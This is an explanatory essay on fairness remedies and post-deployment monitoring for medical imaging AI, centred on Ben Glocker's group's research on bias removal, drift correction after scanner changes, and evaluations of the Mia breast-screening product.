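One popular remedy is fair representation learning, which trains a model so that its internal features do not reveal the patient's group. In a common version, a second network predicts the group from these features, and training penalises the main model when the prediction is correct. Researchers first developed the approach to give each group the same share of positive findings. Others later used it to try to improve diagnosis.

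Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, proved a limit on that later use. They presented the work at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2025. The proof rests on two definitions:

- The method is effective if it removes group information that an ordinary model would have encoded.
- It is harmless if the remaining features keep everything in the image that helps to predict the label in the test data.

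An ideal ordinary model encodes group information only if it helps to predict the training labels. Removing group information therefore has an effect only if that information is useful in the training data, and is harmless only if the information is useless in the test data. These conditions cannot both hold if the two datasets have the same distribution. Removing useful information can improve predictions only if that information is misleading in the test data.

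Real networks are not ideal in this sense. Glocker's group had already recovered race from a network with random weights, so a model may encode group information that it does not need. Removing that information might be harmless but would also have little benefit.

The team checked the argument with 660 training runs on the same 11 combinations of dataset and characteristic. With unaltered data, removing group information left accuracy about the same or lowered it in both groups. They then biased the training data by dropping patients, corrupting images or changing labels in one group, and tested the models on unaltered data. Removing group information helped the disadvantaged group only when the bias was a difference in presentation and the groups were easy to separate, and it made results worse when the groups were hard to separate.

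These findings fit poorly with the earlier framework. *No Fair Lunch* had suggested the method for unfair differences in prevalence, where the new results showed little benefit, and had expressed doubt that any general remedy existed for differences in presentation. A developer who correctly identifies the cause may not yet know which technique will work.

Jones and colleagues also warn of levelling down, which means closing a gap by making results worse for the better-served group without helping the other. In the earlier example, where sensitivity is 90% in group A and 80% in group B, a developer could close the gap by letting the model miss 20 more of the 200 sick patients in A. The model would then score perfectly on the fairness metric without helping anyone in B.

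### Correcting for the wrong groups

Many other remedies give extra weight to a subgroup with poor results. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones et al., 2025), an Oxford-led study that Glocker co-authored, found that this can backfire. The study drew on a real case in which an X-ray model performed better for one sex. Rebalancing the data by sex had not helped. The model was using chest drains and monitoring wires as shortcuts, and these appeared at different rates in men's and women's X-rays. Once researchers balanced the test images for these objects, the model performed equally well for both sexes.

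The team built a similar shortcut into four datasets. In the chest X-rays, pacemakers were correlated with fluid around the lungs in the training data but not in the test data, and the correlation was stronger in one sex than the other. The other datasets contained handwritten digits, celebrity photographs and online comments, each with an equivalent shortcut and pair of subgroups.

Ordinary training left an average accuracy gap of 6.4 percentage points between those subgroups across the four. Two reweighting methods left an average gap of 7.2 points when applied to the same subgroups. When applied to groups defined by the shortcut and the label together, they reduced the gap to 3.2 points and raised accuracy for the worse-served subgroup from 71% to 78%. The gaps varied considerably between runs, but overall performance followed the same pattern.

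Alloula and colleagues conclude that a gap between two groups does not by itself justify applying a remedy to those groups. They still want developers to measure that gap. They suggest that it may be better not to attempt a correction if nobody knows the cause. In their own experiments, they knew the cause because they had created it, and they studied only bias from shortcuts.

### Other researchers' remedies

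*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* is more favourable to removing group information. Yang and colleagues trained 3,456 models on the Boston X-rays, using ordinary training and several correction methods, and tested them on five other collections. On the Boston data, some methods closed large fairness gaps with little loss of AUROC. However, fairness on the Boston data did not reliably predict fairness on the other collections. In 5 of 16 combinations of diagnosis and patient characteristic, the models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere.

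This supports Glocker's view that a good fairness score on one dataset is not enough to show that a model is fair. But Yang and colleagues also found that the models encoding the least demographic information had smaller gaps at new hospitals, on average, than those chosen for their small gaps in Boston. Of the training methods they compared, one that removes group information did best.

Jones's team measured whether each group's accuracy improved, while Yang's team took models with acceptable overall performance and measured how far apart the groups' error rates were. A method can narrow that gap without helping any group, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge this danger, known as levelling down. They also found that models with smaller gaps in error rates often had larger gaps in calibration, meaning that their scores matched real risk less evenly across groups.

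Another proposal is to act on the gap in the clinic without first finding its cause. In *Levelling up as a fair solution in AI enabled cancer screening* (2025), Abdulrahman and Trengove, who work on AI at the drug company GSK, favour a lower threshold for an underserved group so that the test finds more of the group's sick members. Their precedent is a bowel cancer test that measures blood in stool and detects cancer less well in women. They contrast Britain's single threshold of 120 micrograms per gram with Sweden's thresholds of 40 for women and 80 for men. Sweden found more equal shares of the cancers in women and men, but more people had a colonoscopy that found nothing.

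Abdulrahman and Trengove limit the proposal to cases where tests have shown underdiagnosis, the follow-up procedure carries little risk, and a clinician reviews the result. They accept that it does not remove the cause of the gap. Their approach is compatible with the reply Glocker co-signed in the underdiagnosis dispute, which mentioned adjusting thresholds as a possible correction.

Faulty labels are the main weakness. In the invented example above, measured sensitivity was 100% in both groups, so nobody would have known that the mislabelled group needed a lower threshold. Stanley's results suggest that a separate threshold might have helped the Fujifilm subgroup, but developers would have needed correct labels to set it.

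*Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, the consensus recommendations of the STANDING Together initiative, does not endorse or recommend fairness methods, because their validity is still being researched. It does recommend that developers document any thresholds that vary between groups.

### When nobody knows the cause

The main objection to Glocker's approach is that developers often do not know why their groups differ. He and his co-authors concede much of this. For instance, labels taken from radiology reports may reflect both the image and blood tests that the radiologist had seen, so it can be unclear which way the arrows in a causal diagram should point. Castro and colleagues wrote that "the real challenge lies in identifying these very assumptions". *No Fair Lunch* makes the stronger claim that for any training dataset one could construct opposing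 causal accounts that fit equally well.

The authors answer that nobody can avoid such assumptions. A developer who equalises the share of positive findings assumes that differences in prevalence should be removed, and one who equalises sensitivity assumes that the labels can be trusted. Writing the assumptions down lets colleagues dispute them, and even a failed attempt can show what information is missing and which experts to consult. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (Jones and Glocker, 2025) calls for "explicit and falsifiable" assumptions rather than methods that fail silently. The primer is an excerpt from Jones's doctoral thesis, so its wording may owe more to Jones than to Glocker.

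This is a good argument against treating fairness metrics as neutral, but it is less useful to a hospital deciding whether to use a product. Checking a causal assumption usually takes more than the scans and their labels. Experts could reread a sample of scans to look for biased labels, and referral records could show whether one group arrives at a later stage of disease, but many datasets include neither second readings nor referral records.

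The group's experiments do not remove this difficulty, because the researchers mostly introduced the bias themselves and so knew its cause. None of the experiments tested whether developers could draw the right diagram for an unfamiliar dataset, or whether patients would benefit if they did. The ICLR paper partly acknowledges the problem, noting that a proper test needs an unbiased real dataset and that anyone who had one could simply train on it. Real data may also contain both fair and unfair differences, and in 2023 Jones and colleagues knew of no image analysis method that could handle both. They described actively collecting unbiased data as one of the simplest and most effective remedies.

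## What he asks for before and after deployment

A hospital has to decide whether to install a product, and later whether to keep using it, even if nobody has explained every gap between its patient groups. Glocker's research chair covers both decisions. Imperial College London says a major hurdle for medical imaging AI is ensuring that a system is safe for patients and "continues to be safe after deployment". His group has worked out monitoring in more detail than the other safeguards planned under the chair, starting with what to do when a scanner changes.

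### Correcting scores after a scanner change

An update to the software that sharpens mammograms might slightly raise all of a model's scores. The model would still rank cancers above healthy scans as well as before, but it would flag too many women because the decision threshold had not changed. In *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023) proposed a correction that works without knowing which of the new patients have cancer. Screening programmes need this because biopsy results arrive long after the scan. Glocker is the last author, and his co-authors include Kheiron's two founders.

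The method has four steps:

1. Collect the model's scores on a reference set, usually the scans that developers used to choose the threshold.
2. Collect its scores on a recent batch of scans from the changed scanner.
3. For each new score, work out what share of the recent batch scores lower.
4. Replace the new score with the one that holds the same rank in the reference set, and apply the old threshold.

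If F(s) is the share of scans that score s or less, then:

corrected score = F_reference⁻¹(F_recent(score))

Suppose that 10% of scans used to score above the threshold of 0.5. After an update, the top 10% score above 0.62, so the method maps 0.62 back to 0.5. A scan that now scores 0.55 might be in the top 14%. If the top 14% used to score above 0.44, the scan's corrected score is 0.44, which is below the threshold, so the model no longer flags it.

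The team trained a standard network on 12,285 British screening cases and used 3,221 cases from Hologic scanners to set a threshold at which sensitivity equalled specificity. They tested the model on about 4,000 cases from each of three other manufacturers' scanners. AUROC stayed similar on all three, but the balance between missed cancers and false alarms changed. The correction largely restored that balance.

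On the IMS Giotto scanners, the correction raised Youden's J (sensitivity minus the false positive rate) from 0.30 to 0.65. J stayed at about 0.60 on the Siemens scanners and about 0.64 on the GE scanners, where the correction changed the mix of errors without making the model better overall. That change is still useful to a hospital that chose its threshold to get a particular mix of errors.

A recent batch of 250 cases was enough for good results, and 500 gave nearly the best the method could do. Many screening sites see 500 women within days. In simulations of a gradual scanner replacement, the team refitted the correction for each scanner every week, using the previous two weeks of scans, and the model kept its intended balance. They also simulated a software update by sharpening the images, and the model quickly returned to that balance.

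Such updates happen without warning. In *AI in Disease Detection*, Rijken described a hospital where Kheiron's monitoring picked up a sudden change in the number of women called back. The manufacturer had upgraded the scanner's image processing without telling the hospital or the radiologists. Kheiron recalibrated the model.

Google had a similar problem in London, in a study that did not involve Glocker. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, ran Google's mammography system at 12 NHS screening sites without letting it affect care. They had set its thresholds on scans from 2016. AUROC in 2023 was as high as before, but the system would have recalled 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. After about two weeks the team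 raised the thresholds, and the system's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. The number of cancers and recalls varied so much from week to week that it was hard to distinguish drift from chance.

### When the correction misleads

The method forces the recent scores into the old pattern, regardless of why they changed. If the top 10% begins at 0.62 because more women have cancer, the method will still map 0.62 to 0.5 and push some of those women below the threshold. Automatic correction would also have hidden a real rise in disease that Rijken described. When the NHS resumed breast screening after a pause early in the Covid pandemic, Kheiron's model called back more women, and so did the radiologists, because the cancers had had more time to grow.

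Roschewitz and colleagues therefore limit the method to cases where prevalence is roughly stable, or where the hospital knows the new prevalence and can adjust the reference set to match. If the cause of the change is unclear, they advise against automatic correction without further investigation. They suggest waiting a few days between detecting a shift and correcting it, so that a person can look for other causes.

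The correction also cannot help a model that has become worse at ranking patients, because it never changes their order. Everyone scanned on the same machine gets the same correction, so it cannot repair a fault that affects one group of patients more than another. A hospital could restore its average performance and still have a gap between subgroups.

### Identifying what has changed

A hospital needs to know which kind of shift it faces before correcting for it. Roschewitz and colleagues presented a method for this at MICCAI, a medical imaging conference, in 2025. It first runs two statistical tests on a batch of recent scans. One compares the model's scores with those from a reference set. The other compares the images themselves, using features from a second network trained without diagnostic labels to summarise images.

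Neither test is enough alone. With 250 mammography exams, the test on scores detected only 25% of scanner changes, while nearly all versions of the image test detected at least 80%. But the image tests missed more than half of the changes in prevalence, which the test on scores detected well.

If either test finds a shift, the method estimates the prevalence in the new batch from the model's scores and redraws the reference set to match. For example, if 5% of the reference patients have pneumonia and the estimate for the new batch is 10%, it draws a new reference set in which 10% have pneumonia. It then compares the images again. If they no longer differ, prevalence explains the shift. If they still differ, the images have changed for some other reason, and prevalence has changed as well if the scores differed before the adjustment but match after it.

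The team tested the method on chest X-rays, mammograms and photographs of the retina, creating each shift by choosing which images went into the batch. The method correctly identified 85% of prevalence shifts with 500 new images and 95% with 1,000. It identified 89% of scanner changes with 500 images, or 250 exams for mammograms. Combinations of the two shifts were harder to identify, at 85% with 1,000 images.

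The tests also raised a false alarm in about 5% of unchanged batches, and somewhat more often for mammograms. A hospital that ran them weekly could expect two or three false alarms a year. When the images have changed, the method cannot tell a new scanner from a new mix of patients, so staff would still have to check equipment logs and patient records. The method is also not designed to detect the changes in labelling rules that Castro and colleagues had warned about.

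### Kheiron's product as a test of his standards

Mia, a breast screening product, shows how far Kheiron, a company that employed Glocker, met the standards in his research. *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection* (Ng, Oberije and colleagues, 2023), which Glocker co-authored, reports on Mia's use at four Hungarian screening sites. Two radiologists read each mammogram as usual, and Mia could not cancel a recall they had decided on. If they decided against a recall but Mia flagged the scan, another radiologist reviewed it and could recall the woman.

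Across 25,065 screens, this extra check found 24 more cancers, a rise of 7%, and led to 70 more recalls. The widely reported figure of "up to 13%" comes from the first pilot, in which a single senior radiologist at one site found six extra cancers. In routine use, by which time the sites had chosen a stricter threshold to limit their workload, the gain was 5%, or 11 cancers in 15,953 screens.

The staged rollout, with thresholds fixed before each stage, is a good model for introducing such a product. But the study gave no results by age or breast density, although the clinics had recorded both. All four sites used scanners from one manufacturer, and follow-up lasted two to nine months, too short to count the cancers that appear between screening rounds.

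The ARIES study by Oberije and colleagues addressed the missing subgroup results. It used 306,839 archived screens from North London, Devon and Gateshead to simulate Mia as a second reader. In one version, Mia replaced the second radiologist whenever it agreed with the first, and the scan went to a second radiologist when it disagreed. This would have cut human readings by 42.5%. The table gives the cancers found per 1,000 screens.

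| Group | Two human readers | Mia as second reader |
|---|---|---|
| All | 8.1 | 8.0 |
| North London | 8.9 | 8.7 |
| North and East Devon | 8.9 | 8.8 |
| Gateshead | 6.6 | 6.5 |
| Under 60 | 6.2 | 6.1 |
| 60 and over | 10.2 | 10.0 |
| Less dense breasts | 7.6 | 7.5 |
| Denser breasts | 8.9 | 8.8 |
| White | 9.9 | 9.6 |
| Non-White | 8.0 | 7.9 |

Every group passed the study's test because the data ruled out a loss of more than 5% of the cancers that two humans had found. Oberije and colleagues wrote that neither people nor AI should be expected to produce equal outcomes across groups, since prevalence and breast density differ. They used current care as the standard, asking only that AI not systematically make any group worse off than it is now. This is consistent with Glocker's view that a gap between groups does not by itself prove a fault, but a model that repeats an existing unfairness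 would also meet the standard.

The evidence on ethnicity is the most limited. Only the London centre supplied ethnicity data, and 17% of its records had none. The main comparison combined Asian, Black and mixed or other ethnicities into one "non-White" group, so the average could have hidden worse performance for Black women. At the combined group's detection rate, the study's 19,273 screens of Black women would contain only about 150 cancers, too few for a precise test but enough to publish an estimate with a margin of error.

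Both studies came largely from Kheiron, which also funded the Hungarian one. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026), which Glocker did not co-author, is more independent. Its co-authors include the vendor's staff, but the analysis was done independently of the vendor in a secure workspace. Using Mia as an extra reader for 10,889 women in Aberdeen led to the detection of 11 cancers beyond the 106 found by routine screening.

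The Aberdeen study also shows how hard the monitoring advice is to follow. The vendor recommended recalibrating Mia before the study began, but the team lacked the time and faced governance constraints, so they used thresholds from older scans at the same site. They paused all changes to the mammography machines during the study, which a hospital could not do for long. An old coding error in the clinic's software also kept the images of 4,992 women from reaching Mia, a failure that a monitor would not detect if it examined only the scans a model receives.

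The strongest evidence that AI can help in breast screening comes from a Swedish randomised trial of a system other than Mia. Gommers and colleagues (2026) reported results for about 106,000 women in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Radiologists with AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, with no more false alarms. Cancers between screening rounds were 12% less common with AI, but this difference could be due to chance. The trial supports the use of AI in screening, but it cannot show that Mia is equally good.

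### His own demands and those he signed

In New Scientist's *AI helps radiologists spot breast cancer in real-world tests* (2025), Glocker called the result of a German study of 461,818 women "yet another wake-up call for policymakers to accelerate AI adoption". Screening with AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it. He said, "The technology is ready; we now need the policies to follow." He added that AI is safe and effective "with the right integration strategy", and that researchers have to learn this from real use because laboratory tests and simulations cannot easily show it.

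He also welcomed the German radiologists' freedom to choose when to use the AI. This makes the study realistic but weakens the comparison, since the two groups of women may have differed from the start. According to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, 36.4% of the women in the AI group had dense breasts, compared with 31.4% in the other group. Glocker has warned about such differences in his own research.

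In November 2023, Glocker spoke as an employee of the vendor. Brogan quoted him in *New AI tool detects up to 13% more breast cancers than humans alone* as saying that his team was developing methods for the "continuous monitoring of Mia" to support its introduction in Britain and the United States. He hoped that as many women as possible would benefit within a year. His 2026 call for hospitals to adopt AI "at a sensible pace" sounds more cautious. The two positions are compatible if governments quickly remove obstacles to adoption and each hospital then introduces AI in stages, as the Hungarian clinics did.

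The detailed conditions are in papers he co-authored. For developers, the ARIES paper calls for studies on archived data, followed by studies in live use. For hospitals, the 2023 drift paper recommends testing a product on representative local data before relying on it. After deployment, hospitals should audit it regularly, examine cases where the AI and the doctors disagree, and track changes in both the patient population and the scores.

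The same paper recommends that regulators strictly control models that adjust themselves. A manufacturer could agree a "change protocol" with the regulator in advance, setting out which changes it may make and how people will supervise them. Automatic correction would then deal with drift between audits, but would not replace them.

Imperial College London lists the November 2021 STAT piece on fairness in Glocker's press coverage as *In AI development, equality starts with a mandate for fairness and inclusivity*. The entry gives no author, so the title is weak evidence of what Glocker would make compulsory. His publication list includes FUTURE-AI, an international consensus guideline for trustworthy healthcare AI that Lekadir and colleagues published in the *BMJ* in 2025. The guideline and the advice of the UK screening committee's task group on which he sat both reflect what their members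 could agree on, and an individual member may have wanted more or less.

### Dataset standards and existing rules

STANDING Together, an initiative led from Birmingham, focuses on an earlier stage, the data that developers use. More than 350 experts from 58 countries contributed to its recommendations, which appeared on 18 December 2024. AuntMinnie reported that, under the recommendations, those who publish a health dataset should document relevant patient characteristics, identify groups at risk of worse outcomes, and explain any missing information. If individual details could identify or endanger people, the publisher should give totals instead.

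This would supply much of what Glocker's group needs to test subgroups and judge where a gap came from. Glocker and his co-authors had described collecting unbiased data as one of the most effective remedies, but the initiative's leaders are less hopeful about what better data can achieve. Xiaoxuan Liu said that fixing the data to fix the problem is like wiping a mirror to remove a stain from a shirt. The disagreement is partly about the goal, since better data can make a model more accurate for a neglected group without getting more people from that group to a clinic.

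In the University of Birmingham's *Biased health data is a mirror of society*, Liu said that "we must assume that bias exists unless proven otherwise". That puts the burden of proof on the developer, whereas Glocker, replying in the underdiagnosis dispute, asked critics to rule out other explanations before they called a model biased. A hospital can reasonably follow both rules by withholding trust from an untested product and investigating any gap in performance between patient groups before choosing a remedy. However, some European countries, for historical reasons, do not collect data on ethnicity, so hospitals there could not test for ethnic bias.

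Existing rules do not always ensure such evidence. Google's skin app DermAssist reached the European market as a Class I medical device, under rules that let manufacturers certify their own products. *The selective deployment of AI in healthcare* (Vandersluis and Savulescu, 2024) reports that only 46 of the 16,530 samples used to train the underlying model, and only one of the 4,146 used to validate it, came from people with the darkest skin type. Google said it had gathered more data before the launch. The app had no regulatory approval in the United States.

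Kelly and colleagues note that NHS breast screening requires two human readers for each mammogram, so a hospital cannot let AI replace one of them until the national guidelines change. The screening software would also have to change, because during their study it could not automatically record an AI's result.

### Whether to deploy for some groups first

If subgroup tests show that a product helps most patients but harms a minority, that would be a failure under the ARIES standard. But the standard does not specify whether the hospital should withhold the product from everyone or only from the group it harms. Vandersluis, who works on AI at GSK, and Savulescu, a philosopher, defend withholding it only from that group, which they call selective deployment.

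Their first example is a Cambridge model that predicts the course of breast cancer. Its developers used data from almost a million women and left men out, because male breast cancer is rare and behaves differently. Waiting for enough data on men would have denied women a benefit without helping men. Offering the model to men anyway might have led to the wrong treatment.

Melanoma in dark-skinned patients is a harder case of the same problem. It is also rare, but past injustice may be one reason the data are missing. Vandersluis and Savulescu compare a skin app for light-skinned people only with an emergency room that turns dark-skinned people away. They argue that a hospital could simply decide to open its emergency room to everyone, but nobody can make an accurate model just by deciding to if the data do not exist. They concede that the distinction is not sharp, since the data may be missing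 because nobody tried hard enough to collect them, and Google could presumably afford to try.

They attach conditions to selective deployment. Developers should tell patients why the product excludes them and urgently collect the missing data, and the excluded group should get additional services in the meantime. If a product is less accurate for a group but still does its members more good than harm, they would offer it to them too, with accuracy figures for that group.

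All of this depends on knowing which groups a product harms, and even large studies may not show that. Among the 115,973 women in Kelly's archive study, 1,132 were of mixed ethnicity. Google's system had a cancer detection rate about 5 percentage points lower than the first human reader's for these women, but the margin of error ranged from no difference to 16 points lower. From those figures, a hospital could not tell whether excluding these women would protect them or deny them a test that works as well as a radiologist.
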